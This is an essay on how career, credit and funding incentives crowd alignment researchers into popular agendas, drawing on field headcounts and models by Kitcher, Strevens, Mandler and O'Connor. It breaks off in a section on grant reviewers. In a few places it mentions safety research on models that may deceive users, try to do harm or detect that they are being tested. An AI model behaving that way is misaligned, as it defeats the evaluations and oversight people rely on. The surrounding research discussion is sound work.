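# How career and publication incentives pull alignment researchers toward popular agendas

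## What makes a research agenda popular, and when is it too popular?

*Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* defines alignment research as work on how to build and run AI systems that follow human intent, avoid causing harm as they do so and stay under human oversight. It was published by the AI Security Institute, a UK government body that tests advanced AI models and funds work on their safety. Nobody has yet shown which methods would achieve this for systems far more capable than today's, so researchers pursue many lines of work at once. A *research agenda* is a line of work with its own problem, methods and account of how it would make AI safer. A field's *portfolio* is how it divides its people and money among its agendas.

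New alignment researchers usually choose an agenda while they depend on other people for training, a first publication and a salary. If those people favour agendas that are already popular, newcomers will tend to follow, and the field may end up with too many researchers on some problems and too few on others.

Alignment research agendas include interpretability, evaluations and scalable oversight. Interpretability researchers try to understand what a model has learned and why it behaves as it does. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats mechanistic interpretability as the approach within this field that studies the network's internal mechanisms. Evaluations test whether a model has some capability, such as breaking into computer systems, or some tendency, such as deceiving its users. Researchers working on scalable oversight look for ways to supervise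 systems whose work people cannot easily check, for instance by having two models argue against each other before a judge. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI companies increasingly use AI to oversee AI, and that their human staff may struggle to verify the result.

Control researchers assume that a model may be trying to do harm, and design restrictions and monitoring that would work even if it is. *The Alignment Project by UK AISI*, a call for research proposals, distinguishes control, which stops a system from carrying out dangerous actions it may attempt, from alignment in the narrow sense, which builds a system that does not attempt them. In the broad sense, alignment research covers both. Theory researchers look for mathematical definitions of things like agency and goals, hoping for results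 that would apply to systems nobody has built yet.

The boundaries between research agendas are unclear. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, Arb Research's catalogue of a year's public work, sorts the field into about 70 agendas. Its *Methodology* says that an agenda may be held together by a method, an aim or just a circle of people around a leader. Some agendas are tightly defined, like the work on "circuits" at the AI company Anthropic, while others are huge and have no leader. Whether an agenda counts as overcrowded can depend on where its boundaries are drawn, so anyone making that claim has to define them first.

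### How many people there are

The most detailed headcount of the field, from September 2025, lists about 70 organisations doing technical safety research, with roughly 600 full-time equivalents (two half-time researchers count as one). Another 500 or so worked on policy, governance and advocacy. In 2022 the same analyst had estimated 300 technical researchers and 100 others. A curve fitted to the technical figures from 2010 onwards shows the number of people growing by 21% a year and the number of organisations by 24%.

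The largest categories are miscellaneous technical research, the safety of large language models, and interpretability. The miscellaneous category is a catch-all that includes scalable oversight and attacks on models and defences against them, and "safety of language models" is nearly as broad. So interpretability is the largest category recognisable as an agenda.

These numbers are rough. The analyst searched for organisations, looked at their staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, and then made an intuitive guess. Each organisation got a single label, so all 40 of the safety researchers credited to Anthropic count as interpretability, while all 30 at Google DeepMind count as miscellaneous. The interpretability total therefore includes Anthropic researchers who work on other things and leaves out Google DeepMind's well-known interpretability team, and the size of these errors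 is unknown.

The growth rate is also uncertain. The fitted curve gives every organisation its 2025 headcount for every year since its founding, so it counts 30 safety researchers at DeepMind in 2010. This inflates the early years and makes growth look slower than it was. Doubling from 300 to 600 in three years would mean growth of about 26% a year, but some of that increase comes from finding organisations that the earlier list missed. A fair estimate is above 20% a year.

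A count of organisations also leaves out people who do safety work elsewhere, most obviously researchers at universities and many Chinese institutes. The figures for listed organisations can also be low. The count includes 10 researchers at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, but one of the center's own staff puts the number at 18. Conference papers show how large the outside population may be. At three leading machine learning conferences, safety papers rose from 0.3% of accepted papers in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, according to a count that used a language model to sort titles and abstracts. Only about one in six of the 2026 safety papers had a traceable link to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with five out of nine in 2019.

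The size of the field depends even more on how it is defined than on the missing names. The 2025 catalogue puts more than 500 people, "in some sense", on what it calls iterative alignment, the routine work of adjusting a model's outputs until it behaves acceptably, which the big AI companies do on every product. Including them nearly doubles the field. Article counts also differ. ETO's *AI safety* page, from the Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University, counts 11,829 English-language safety articles with an American author between 2019 and 2024. It gives this as 21% of the world total, which implies some 56,000 articles. The dataset behind *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, an independent history of the field's money and publications up to mid-2026, has fewer than 4,000 papers for 2021 to 2024. Both counts may be accurate, since they define the field differently.

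### Three things "popular" can mean

People who call an agenda popular may mean that many researchers work on it, that it gets a lot of attention in papers and discussion, or that it has many openings for newcomers. Agendas are often popular in one sense but not another.

How popular an agenda looks can depend on whether one counts people or papers. Within interpretability, sparse coding breaks a model's internal activity into a small number of active and, ideally, meaningful components, while pragmatic interpretability applies simpler tools to concrete safety problems and gives up on complete explanations. The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety estimates 50 to 100 full-time equivalents in its *Sparse Coding* entry and 30 to 60 in its *Pragmatic interpretability* entry. By these estimates, sparse coding has less than twice as many people, but it has about fifteen times as many listed outputs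 for the year (44 to 3). Some of that gap must come from how papers are classified, since a paper that uses a simple tool to catch a model lying can easily be listed under lie detection, and the compilers spent only about two hours on each entry.

Funding gives another ranking, but grant totals alone can mislead. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* counts 657 papers on mechanistic interpretability in 2025, up from 69 in 2021, but only about $1 million in itemised grants over the whole period. By its estimate, that is 37 times the attention the grants would predict. However, interpretability also has funding outside grants. Anthropic pays its interpretability researchers out of company funds, and the same dataset separately records $50 million of venture capital for one interpretability start-up, Goodfire. Evaluations, by contrast, received about $97 million in grants, nearly all of it in 2024 and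 2025 and most of it from governments.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, began as a safety agenda. Papers on it and its close relatives rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025. Over the same period, it stopped being a safety topic and became the standard way to finish training a commercial chatbot. This group has the most papers of any agenda here, but few people would now call RLHF the fashionable choice for a newcomer to alignment.

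Openings are the hardest of the three to count and the most important for newcomers, who can only join an agenda that has a place for them. An agenda pursued by a few senior teams inside companies may have many researchers but few openings. A funder can create openings very quickly. The largest private funder of AI safety did something like this in early 2025 with the *Open Philanthropy Technical AI Safety RFP*, which offered about $40 million over five months for work in 21 named research areas.

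Research fellowships, which train newcomers for a few months under experienced researchers, were on course to graduate between 2,000 and 2,500 fellows in 2026, three or four times the field's entire technical headcount in 2025. Many of those fellows will not stay, but if even a modest fraction do and favor the same agendas, they could shift the balance of the field's research within a year or two.

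### When popular becomes too popular

An agenda's *marginal value* is how much one more researcher would add to it, given the people already working on it. An agenda is *crowded* when so many people work on it that the next researcher would add more elsewhere, so a big agenda is not necessarily a crowded one.

A small calculation shows why size alone proves nothing. Write V(n) for the value an agenda yields with n researchers, so that its marginal value is V(n + 1) − V(n). Suppose, purely for illustration, that value grows with the square root of headcount (four times the people, twice the value), and give each agenda a weight w for how much its problem matters. Then

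V(n) = w√n

Suppose agenda A has 100 researchers and a weight of 10, and agenda B has 4 researchers and a weight of 1. One more person adds about 0.50 to A and about 0.24 to B. So A should get the next recruit, even though it is already 25 times as large as B. B is overstaffed with four people, since the best division of all 104 researchers would leave it with one.

If A's weight falls to 2 and nothing else changes, the next person adds only 0.10 to A. A is now crowded, although it wasn't before with the same headcounts.

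Real disputes about crowding are over the quantities this example made up. Two researchers can agree on every headcount and still disagree about w, because one expects interpretability to catch deceptive models and the other does not. They can also disagree about the shape of the curve. Under the square root, each new person adds less than the last. But a lone researcher on a young agenda has no colleagues to find errors and no shared tools, so the fifth person may well add more than the second. Where that holds, a tiny agenda should get either a proper team or nobody, because one extra person would add little.

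The answer also depends on who the extra person is. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are economists who study how rules and incentives shape behaviour, and the Alignment Project is funding them to apply that work to AI systems. They would presumably add much less to interpretability, however important it may be. The project's organisers seem to have had this in mind when they divided their call into questions for separate disciplines.

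Funders do consider marginal value, though they rarely use the term. The Singapore Consensus lists problems that matter, such as AI-enabled cyberattacks and models that can tell when they are being tested. The organisers of the Alignment Project also considered who was already working on each problem, and chose areas that they think the safety community "currently underrates". But their own research partly shaped the list. Scalable oversight and debate fill a large part of the alignment questions, and the organisers explain that the level of detail largely reflects what their teams and collaborators had been working on, not what they consider most important.

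### How a newcomer arrives at a topic

Most entrants begin with a course or a reading group, and they have to discover any agenda missing from the syllabus on their own. The *Shallow review* exists partly to show new researchers their options. It tries to include early and hard-to-describe work, but admits that its entries "mostly capture legible work on legible problems", meaning problems on which a person could already write a paper. A *legible result* is one whose quality an outsider can judge quickly, such as a better score on a test or an accepted paper. The review therefore gives newcomers more detail about work that is already well established. It was also less reliable in at least one entry, on neglected approaches, which gave invented titles for the papers it linked to, as a member of the group concerned pointed out.

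The next step is a fellowship. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) describes programmes that take applicants from outside the usual academic and company channels. Most do not require a doctorate or earlier publications. They run once or twice a year with short application windows, and many accept fewer than 3% of applicants. In a programme such as MATS, which pairs new researchers with mentors, the mentors' interests affect who gets in and what fellows work on. They may well affect the choice of topic even earlier, when applicants guess what a mentor would like to read and write their applications to suit.

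The fellowship is usually meant to produce a first paper, and the leading machine learning conferences accept between 20% and 30% of submissions. A fellow with three months to work and a job search afterward has an obvious reason to prefer a project that can be finished by the deadline and that reviewers can easily judge.

After that the entrant needs a job or a grant. Employers hire for the agendas they already pursue. Grant-makers publish lists of research areas, and applicants write their proposals to fit them. The Open Philanthropy call began with a 300-word expression of interest, which leaves little room to argue that the funder has overlooked a whole area. The Alignment Project, by contrast, invited proposals from outside its list. It received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. Its staff judged the first round on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability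 and the strength of the team. They then worked with the shortlisted applicants on their plans, their budgets and their explanations of how the research would make AI safer, so the funder helped shape the projects before funding them.

Some of this influence is persuasion, as when a mentor convinces a fellow to switch topics. Some is selection, where the mentor takes the applicant who already wanted to work on the favoured topic, and the others leave the field or move to another part of it. Both lead to the same mix of research, so readers cannot tell from a list of publications which one happened. The difference matters a lot to the researchers, because a fellow who was persuaded may have given up a better idea, while one who was selected may be working on exactly what they would have chosen if their career were not at stake.

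## Why would researchers with the same goal crowd into one agenda?

Researchers can all want AI to go well, weigh the evidence honestly and still divide themselves badly among agendas. Philosophers and economists have studied how this happens, using simple mathematical models of scientists choosing what to work on. The models are about science in general, so they can show that a mechanism is possible and what it depends on, but not how strong it is in alignment research.

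### Everyone picks the best-looking method

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray photographs, or they can guess and build models out of toy parts. Everyone agrees that a single chemist has a better chance with X-rays, so they all use X-rays. If only model-building could have found the structure, the whole community fails.

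Geologists came close to this with continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysical calculations seemed to show that the forces needed to move continents were impossibly large. A few geologists, most notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory anyway. Kitcher thinks geology was better off because they did, even if du Toit was unreasonable by the standards of the time.

In the formal version, each method has a *return function*, which gives its chance of success when n people work on it. The chance is zero with nobody working on the method, rises as people join and levels off at a ceiling set by how promising the method is. Kitcher assumes that everyone knows these functions, that any answer is recognisably right or wrong and, to keep the algebra short, that the two methods cannot both succeed. One version of the function is

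p(n) = c(1 − e^(−kn))

where c is the ceiling and k measures how quickly the method responds to extra people. With N people in all, the best number to put on the more promising method is

n = (kN + ln c₁ − ln c₂) / 2k

Dividing the group between the two methods is better whenever ln c₁ − ln c₂ is less than kN. This is more likely when the group is large, the methods are similarly promising, or they respond quickly to effort. But researchers who judge each method only on its own merits will all choose the more promising one, even when the group would do better to divide.

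The assumption that answers are recognisable fits alignment badly. Chemists can check a proposed structure, but alignment researchers don't agree on what would show that an agenda has worked, so they may disagree about c even after years of results.

### Ambition as a remedy

Kitcher then supposes that the chemists instead want to win a prize. If a method works, everyone using it has an equal chance of the prize, so each of its n users has a p(n)/n chance of winning, where p(n) is the probability that the method works with n people using it. Each additional user reduces the others' shares, and eventually a chemist has a better chance of winning with the less promising method because it has fewer users. If both methods respond quickly to effort, the chemists divide themselves roughly in proportion to the methods' prospects. When the prospects are similar, that is close to the best division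 possible. So a community of prize-seekers can do better than one in which everyone chooses the method they think is most likely to work.

Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, treats any system of scientific rewards as a device for allocating people and resources among research programmes. Under the priority rule, scientists give the credit for a discovery to whoever made it first, and little or none to those close behind. The rule therefore suits problems where a second success adds little benefit for society.

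### An invented example

This made-up example shows when credit fails to spread researchers across agendas. Twenty researchers choose between agendas A and B. An agenda with n people succeeds with probability c(1 − 0.9ⁿ), where c is 0.5 for A and 0.2 for B. This is Kitcher's function with k at about 0.105. The expected number of successes is the sum of the two probabilities. Suppose also that a successful agenda earns one unit of credit, shared equally among the people working on it.

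| People on A | People on B | Expected successes | Credit each person on A expects | Credit each person on B expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0.439 | 0.0220 | none there |
| 19 | 1 | 0.452 | 0.0228 | 0.0200 |
| 14 | 6 | 0.479 | 0.0275 | 0.0156 |

The best split is 14 to 6. But a researcher's expected share of the credit is at least 0.0220 on A, even when all 20 work there, and at most 0.0200 on B, even for someone working there alone. So if all 20 start on A, they will stay there, and if they start at the best split, people on B will leave for A until nobody is left on B.

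The group would gain if one researcher moved from A to B, since the move would lower A's chance of success by only 0.0068 and raise B's by 0.0200. The mover would give up 0.0220 of credit on A, though, because most of the credit the twentieth person there receives would otherwise have gone to the other 19. On a crowded agenda, a person's credit, which is their share of a success, can be very different from their marginal value, which is how much likelier they make that success.

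Kitcher's encouraging result doesn't apply here because each agenda's chance of success rises slowly as people join. If 0.9 becomes 0.5 in the formula, a handful of people can nearly exhaust an agenda. Credit-seekers then settle at 15 to 5, with 0.694 expected successes, compared with 0.699 for the best split and 0.500 for all 20 on A. So credit-seeking divides researchers almost as well as a planner could if agendas fill up quickly, but doesn't divide them at all if each can absorb dozens of people before returns drop much. Nobody knows which case describes interpretability or scalable oversight.

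Suppose we return to 0.9, but bad news about A swaps the values of c after all 20 have joined it, making A the weak agenda at 0.2 and B the strong one at 0.5. Each person on A then expects 0.0088, while a mover to B expects 0.050, so credit for success would draw people away immediately. All 20 will stay only if working on A gives each of them a private career benefit worth more than 0.041, nearly five times the credit they now expect from the research. The benefit might be a mentor who only knows A's methods, a paper that is almost finished or employers who are hiring for A. If all 20 stay, the group has 0.176 expected successes when it could have 0.479.

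A smaller career benefit can help. At 0.020, ten people leave for B and ten stay, which gives 0.456 expected successes. With no benefit, everyone ends up on B and expected successes are 0.439. A modest reward for staying on an unfashionable agenda can keep a useful minority there, much as stubbornness kept du Toit working on continental drift. The effect depends on the size of the reward and which agenda it is attached to.

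### Agendas that need a team

Kitcher also considers methods that need a critical mass. The chance of success rises slowly at first, speeds up and then levels off:

p(n) = c(3n² − 2n³/m) / m²

If it takes 10 people to exhaust a method, one person working alone gets about 3% of its full chance of success, and five people get half. A lone researcher therefore gains almost nothing by leaving the popular method, and everyone may stay even when five who left together would all be better off. Larger communities are more likely to get stuck this way.

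Kitcher's remedy is to let people move in groups. If a laboratory director switches method and the students have to follow, the new method may reach critical mass at once. He concludes that some local autocracy can make a scientific community more flexible. In alignment research, a mentor could move several fellows together, or a funder could pay several teams to start on a neglected area at the same time. This only helps where the neglected agenda needs a team. In the invented example, each person added to B contributes less than the one before, so a group that moved together would do no better than a lone mover.

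### Where the priority rule stops working

Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, point out that the models of Kitcher and Strevens suit races with a definite finish, such as the race for the structure of DNA, where finding the answer a second time is of little use. They think that in most science, research groups pursue related questions on a broad topic and build on each other's findings, and a discovery by one group doesn't end the work of the others.

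On most alignment agendas, a fellow who applies a known method to a new model, or measures a known problem in a slightly different way, hasn't been beaten to a result and can still publish. The fiftieth person on a popular agenda therefore loses much less credit to crowding than Kitcher's equal shares would suggest, so the main incentive that is supposed to push people elsewhere is weaker.

Weisberg and Muldoon simulated scientists choosing among approaches to the same topic. Their model is a landscape in which each location is an approach, meaning a combination of question, instruments, analysis and background theory, and height represents how significant the results would be. The scientists start in low places and can see only the ground they or others have covered. Some ignore everyone else and climb. "Followers" are biased towards approaches that others have already tried, and "mavericks"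 avoid them. A population of only followers did worse than one whose members ignored each other, and a population of mavericks did far better than either. Adding mavericks to a population of followers also made the followers more productive. The landscape has only two dimensions and a few smooth hills, though, so the size of the mavericks' advantage may not carry over to real fields.

In later simulations, *Modeling herding behavior and its risks* (Weisberg, 2013) found that herding is surprisingly robust. Rewarding researchers for taking risks had a small but significant effect on the community's progress.

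Strevens raises a similar concern in *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013), which examines how the priority rule can leave one research programme with far more people than is optimal. He still thinks the rule usually gives roughly the right result. He also notes that funders have some power to correct it, through schemes that draw scientists into neglected areas and grants that determine where junior positions exist. He considers this power tiny compared with that of an imaginary planner who could assign every scientist. Alignment may be an exception, because it is a small field in which a few funders pay for a large part of the work outside companies.

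Other philosophers doubt that the priority rule deserves this praise. Romero (2017), in *Novelty vs. Replicability*, argues that the defence by Kitcher and Strevens assumes that published findings replicate, and that the rule discourages the replications that would check this. If Romero is right, researchers can keep joining an agenda whose early results were wrong. Rubin and Schneider (2020), in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, argue that the way news of a discovery spreads through a community undermines the view that the priority rule rewards people fairly and puts them where society needs them.

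### The next safe project

Researchers might crowd together even if they cared only about the value of their work and never duplicated anyone else's. *Maximizing the value of science* (Mandler, 2011) models scientists who choose projects one after another, each knowing how all earlier projects turned out. In the model, a successful project raises the expected value of projects that build directly on it, while a project that opens a new field has an expected value of zero.

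In Mandler's simplest illustration, the first project in any field is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1. Each later project is equally likely to be worth 1 more or 1 less than the one before it. After a first success, the next project in that field has an expected value of 1, compared with 0 for opening a new field. So each scientist continues in the existing field until its value turns negative.

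A new field is worth more to science than its first project. If the field turns out well, other people can follow up on it, and if it turns out badly, they can drop it after one project. Whoever opens the field bears the risk, but most of the benefit goes to those who come later. Economists call this benefit to others an externality, meaning an effect that the person choosing doesn't take into account. It leads researchers to prefer small variations on what already works.

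Mandler's historical case is particle physics in the late 1960s, when much of the field had abandoned quantum field theory for the fashionable "bootstrap" model. Physicists in the Soviet Union, cut off from the centre of bootstrap research on the American west coast, kept working on gauge fields, which later became the basis of the standard model. Mandler concludes that slower communication can sometimes help science, because isolated researchers are more likely to try something new. Alignment researchers have little of this isolation, because they post much of their work online and many of them live in a few cities.

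In the model, citations sometimes solve this problem, because the founder of a field gets cited by everyone who follows. But a new field has to succeed before anyone cites it, so scientists who want citations may avoid opening risky fields for the same reason as everyone else. Under other conditions, citations lead scientists to open too many new fields.

### Who joins the race

Mandler's scientists are interchangeable. In Bergstrom, Foster and Song (2016), in *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems*, they differ in "scientific capital", a single number for ability, equipment, money and connections. A big problem appears, and each scientist decides whether to give up ordinary research and enter the race. Entering has a fixed cost F for learning the techniques or equipping a laboratory. The first to solve the problem wins a prize V, and everybody else gets nothing. A scientist with capital h, in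 a race whose entrants have total capital H, expects

(V − xd)·h/H − F

where d is the difficulty of the problem and x is the value of the ordinary work given up, per unit of capital and time. Each entrant's chance of winning is its share of the total capital.

In one of their examples, Alice has capital of 10, Bob 5 and Carol 4. The prize is 20, the difficulty 5, the cost of lost time 1 and the entry cost 4. If Alice and Bob enter, Alice expects to gain 6 and Bob to gain 1. Carol would expect to lose 0.84 by joining them, so she stays out. Alice and Carol could also form a stable pair, with Bob staying out, but they show that mistakes would hurt Carol more than Bob and treat Alice and Bob as the more likely outcome. In general, they predict that the scientists with the most capital enter and the rest stay out.

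This seems to be the opposite of the worry in alignment that newcomers crowd into popular agendas. Entry cost may explain the difference. Bergstrom and colleagues expect it to fall quickly once the way forward is known, as techniques become standardised. If it falls from 4 to 3 in their example, Carol also enters and all three are in the race. A popular agenda with tutorials, shared code and a list of open problems has a low entry cost. Newcomers also have no established research to give up. On this reading, senior people start a race and beginners join once the entry cost has fallen.

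A race to solve a problem can attract too many researchers or too few. Scientists weigh the effort of entering against their own chance of winning, and part of that chance comes at the expense of rivals. Society benefits only if the problem gets solved sooner. A field could therefore add researchers to a problem that would have been solved almost as fast without them. It could also neglect an urgent problem because the reward for solving it is small compared with the solution's value to the public.

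Bergstrom and colleagues also found that sharing partial results, which most scientists regard as plainly good, can slow a solution down. In their example, two microbiologists, Daniela and Elton, face a problem with two equally difficult stages, but the second earns half as much credit as the first and takes more resources to enter. If they can publish the first stage separately, Elton drops out after it and Daniela finishes alone. If only a complete solution earns credit, both stay to the end, and the value to society is 55.28 instead of 51.03. Bergstrom and colleagues cite a computational biology experiment in which more people took part when nobody had to disclose partial results.

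In a 2011 model by Kleinberg and Oren, seemingly unfair credit, such as extra recognition for people who are already famous, can spread scientists efficiently across problems. In some cases, though, no way of dividing credit achieves this.

### Rewards for what can be measured

The reward discussed so far is credit for a success, but a junior researcher usually needs something sooner, such as a paper or a good score on a benchmark. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, the economists Bengt Holmstrom and Paul Milgrom (1991) analyze what happens when an employer can reward only part of what it wants. One of their examples is paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics of such schemes fear that teachers will drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and the ability to write.

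In the model, a worker divides effort between two tasks. The employer can measure only one of them, and pays a fixed wage plus a bonus proportional to the measurement. The tasks are equally tiring, so working more on one makes working on the other harder. Holmstrom and Milgrom also assume that people enjoy work up to a point and will do that much without a bonus, dividing their time however the employer asks. The job is worthless if nobody does the unmeasured task.

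Any positive bonus then leads the worker to put every hour into the measured task, because an hour on the unmeasured task earns no money. The employer gets nothing of value as a result. With no bonus, the worker does a reasonable amount of both. The best contract is therefore a fixed wage, even if the measurement is accurate and the worker doesn't mind financial risk. In less extreme versions, the bonus should be smaller when the competing tasks are harder to measure.

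In alignment, the measured task is producing results that others can easily evaluate, and the unmeasured one might be working out whether an agenda would help with systems far more capable than today's. If fellowships and employers strongly reward papers, a junior researcher has a reason to spend less time on the unmeasured task and to prefer agendas where it hardly comes up. Several agendas could be popular for this reason alone.

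The analogy is a weaker guide to remedies, because Holmstrom and Milgrom's employer only needs to motivate a worker already hired, while mentors and funders also use results to find out who is good. If mentors and funders stopped looking at papers, they might have to rely on reputation or personal connections, which could make newcomers even more dependent on people in popular agendas. However, Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that employers should group easily measured tasks into one job with strong incentives and hard-to-measure tasks into another with weak ones. A research organisation could do this by giving some people secure salaries and several years to work on questions that produce few papers.

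### Crowding without anyone choosing it

All these models assume that individuals respond to incentives. O'Connor (2019), in *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science*, shows that a field can change even if none of its members change how they work. Her simulation has 100 laboratories, about half of them conservative and half risk-taking, and none changes its type. Conservative projects succeed 80% of the time and earn 1 unit of credit. Risky projects succeed less often but earn between 2 and 20 units, depending on the run. Each risky laboratory has its own success rate, drawn at random, and between a quarter and a half of them never succeed.

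In every round, the oldest laboratory in a random sample closes. The laboratory with the most credit in another random sample trains a student, who opens a new laboratory of the same type. Types that earn more credit therefore tend to spread, as in natural selection.

In the simulation, selection often favours risky laboratories even though they fail so often. With a payoff of 10, risky laboratories had an expected credit of about 0.5 units per round at the start, against 0.8 for conservative ones, yet the two types were equally likely to take over. Credit varies more among risky laboratories, so they make up most of the few at the very top, which are the ones that leave successors. Stronger competition for places made risk-taking more common, contrary to the usual view that competition makes scientists cautious.

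The result changes when success is hard to pass on. A student of someone who documents salamander ecology can document more of it, but a student of Einstein can't count on repeating Einstein's success. When O'Connor gave the students of risky laboratories a new random success rate instead of their mentor's, conservative science tended to dominate, at least when the reward for risk was moderate.

An agenda with a method that students can repeat on the next model would spread in the same way, with each mentor producing several future mentors, even if nobody chose it for strategic reasons. If agendas spread this way, making individual researchers braver or better informed wouldn't help much, because what matters is whose students get positions. O'Connor presents the simulation as showing only that this is possible, and warns that it leaves out the pressure on young researchers to publish on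 their own within a short time, which could favour dependable projects even more. That pressure is high in three-month fellowships.

### Reading the crowd as evidence

People may also join a crowd because they think its members know something. Economists call one version of this an information cascade, in which people see what others chose but not what those others knew. The standard models come from two 1992 papers, one by Banerjee and one by Bikhchandani and colleagues. Mandler contrasts these models with his own, in which scientists share all their information.

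Suppose one of two agendas, A and B, is better, and newcomers choose between them one at a time. Each newcomer has a private hint, perhaps from reading a few papers, that points to the better agenda two times out of three. The first newcomer's hint points to A, so they pick A. The second sees this choice and picks A if their own hint agrees. If their hint points to B, the evidence is balanced, and they follow their hint and pick B.

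If the first two newcomers both picked A, the third knows that two hints favoured A. Even if their own hint favours B, the evidence is two to one for A, so they pick A. Since they would pick A whatever their hint, later newcomers can't learn anything about that hint from their choice. The fourth newcomer is therefore in the same position as the third and also picks A, as does everyone after that, so a hundred people may end up on A because of two hints.

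With these numbers, the crowd eventually settles on the worse agenda one time in five. If 100 newcomers had compared hints and voted, they would almost never have chosen it. Each person chose sensibly, but once the cascade began, nobody's private information reached the others. A less careful newcomer may do even worse by counting the hundred people on A as a hundred independent judgements.

Each extra person on A makes it look better to a researcher who treats the crowd as evidence, whereas in Kitcher's model each one makes A less attractive to credit-seekers, because the credit is divided further. Both effects can act on the same person, and which is stronger probably depends on experience. Senior researchers can judge an agenda themselves and know how little credit is left, while a newcomer has weak hints and can see mainly where everyone else went.

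An information cascade requires people's private information to stay private. Alignment researchers publish their reasons and argue about them constantly, so a pure cascade is unlikely among people who read those arguments. It is more plausible among applicants who have only a few weeks to choose a topic.

Cascades are also fragile because so little evidence supports them. In the example, one public finding against A that is as informative as two private hints would cancel the crowd's lead, and newcomers would go back to following their own judgement. Career benefits, by contrast, can keep researchers on A even when everyone knows it has become the weaker agenda. In the invented example with 20 researchers, a private benefit above 0.041 is enough to keep them there.

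## What do studies of other sciences show about rewards and topic choice?

Models like Kitcher's can show how researchers might crowd into one agenda, but not how strongly rewards influence real scientists' choice of topic. Several groups have tried to measure this influence in other sciences, most often in biomedicine, where librarians tag papers with standard keywords that let researchers follow a topic through millions of articles. A few of these studies can show cause and effect because chance or an outside event determined which scientists faced which conditions. The rest find correlations, such as between a topic's size and the number of new papers on it, without establishing the cause.

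### Large topics attract more new papers

Li, Yang and colleagues (2016), in *Do Mathematicians, Economists and Biomedical Scientists Trace Large Topics More Strongly*, looked at where new papers appear in four disciplines. They found that the number of new papers a topic attracts is roughly proportional to

k^α

where k is the number of papers already on the topic. If α were 0, a topic's size would make no difference. If it were 1, a topic ten times as large as another would attract ten times as many new papers. The table gives their exponents, with the effect each implies for a topic ten times as large.

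| Discipline | α in top journals | New papers, ten times larger topic | α in other journals | New papers, ten times larger topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 0.59 | 3.9 times as many | 0.73 | 5.4 times as many |
| Mathematics | 0.68 | 4.8 times as many | 0.92 | 8.3 times as many |
| Economics | 0.52 | 3.3 times as many | 0.64 | 4.4 times as many |
| Biomedical science | 0.33 | 2.1 times as many | 0.45 | 2.8 times as many |

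All these exponents are below 1, so large topics attract more papers than small ones but grow more slowly relative to their size. On these figures, researchers would not all end up on one topic. Mathematicians follow large topics the most, though they often describe themselves as led by pure interest. Li and colleagues can't tell whether scientists choose large topics because they are safer for a career or because they are more valuable, since nobody has an objective measure of a topic's value.

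A prize gives a topic sudden prestige, which makes it a useful test of whether prestige attracts researchers. Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2020), in *Scientific Prizes and the Extraordinary Growth of Scientific Topics*, linked 405 prizes to 11,539 topics on which the winners had worked. They matched each topic with five others in the same discipline that had grown at the same pace for the previous ten years. Ten years after the prize, the prizewinning topics had 40% more papers and 37% more new entrants than their matches, and almost half of the entrants were publishing for the first time. Funding doesn't seem to explain the growth, since it stayed flat after the prize in the 2,853 topics for which they had grant records from the US National Institutes of Health.

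Jin and colleagues present the link between prizes and topic growth as an association, not a causal effect. Prize committees may be good at spotting topics that are about to take off, and matching topics on past growth can't rule that out. Growth was larger when the prize honoured recent work, which fits both explanations. A recent discovery leaves more for newcomers to do, but its topic is also the kind that would have grown anyway.

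### Risky projects earn more citations when they work

*Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans, 2013) used about 6.5 million abstracts to map which chemicals biomedical scientists had studied together. A paper could repeat a known link between two chemicals, link two known chemicals for the first time or introduce a new chemical. Between 1983 and 2008, 85.8% of the links in published papers repeated known ones. That share barely changed, even as the number of untried links per known link rose from 22 to 188.

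Riskier papers received more citations on average. Papers that only repeated known links averaged 8.38 citations, compared with 11.00 for papers with a new link and 12.90 for papers with a new chemical. A scientist who cares only about citations should therefore try a new link if such projects succeed at least 76% as often as conservative ones, and a new chemical if they succeed at least 65% as often. Foster and colleagues think the real success rates are probably lower, which would make the conservative project the better career move.

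The weak point of the argument is its judgement of how often new links succeed, because an index of publications omits failed projects. If new links succeeded 80% as often as repeat work, the expected reward would justify the risk, and something else would have to explain why repeat work is so common. Scientists take more risks than the calculation would justify under its pessimistic assumption about success. Foster and colleagues suggest that they do so in the hope of fame, since the winners of 137 prizes in biomedicine and chemistry had published novel combinations more often than typical scientists.

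The timing of rewards matters as well as their size. In *Bias against novelty in science*, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan traced the citations of 1,056,936 articles published in 2001 and measured how far each combined earlier knowledge in new ways. Highly novel papers had less impact early on and more later (Nesvisky 2016). A fellow who will be looking for a job in three months can't wait for those later citations the way a tenured professor can.

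Novelty is not always rewarded, even in the long run. Uzzi and colleagues found in 2013 that the papers with the highest impact mixed unusual combinations of earlier work with conventional ones, according to *Density, asymmetry and citation dynamics in scientific literature* (2025). One scientist, whom Inside Science asked about a biomedical paper that Evans co-wrote, argued that synthesis and step-by-step progress can matter more than disruption, but also thought that very little truly innovative research gets past an NIH panel of established, well-funded people.

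### Reviewers are hard on their own field and on very novel ideas

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) ran a real grant competition at a US medical school to test how reviewers behave (*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*). It attracted 150 short proposals on hormone-related disease. The organisers recruited 142 researchers from inside and outside that specialty and gave each 15 randomly chosen proposals to score from 1 to 10. Reviewers did not know who had written the proposals or who else was scoring them.

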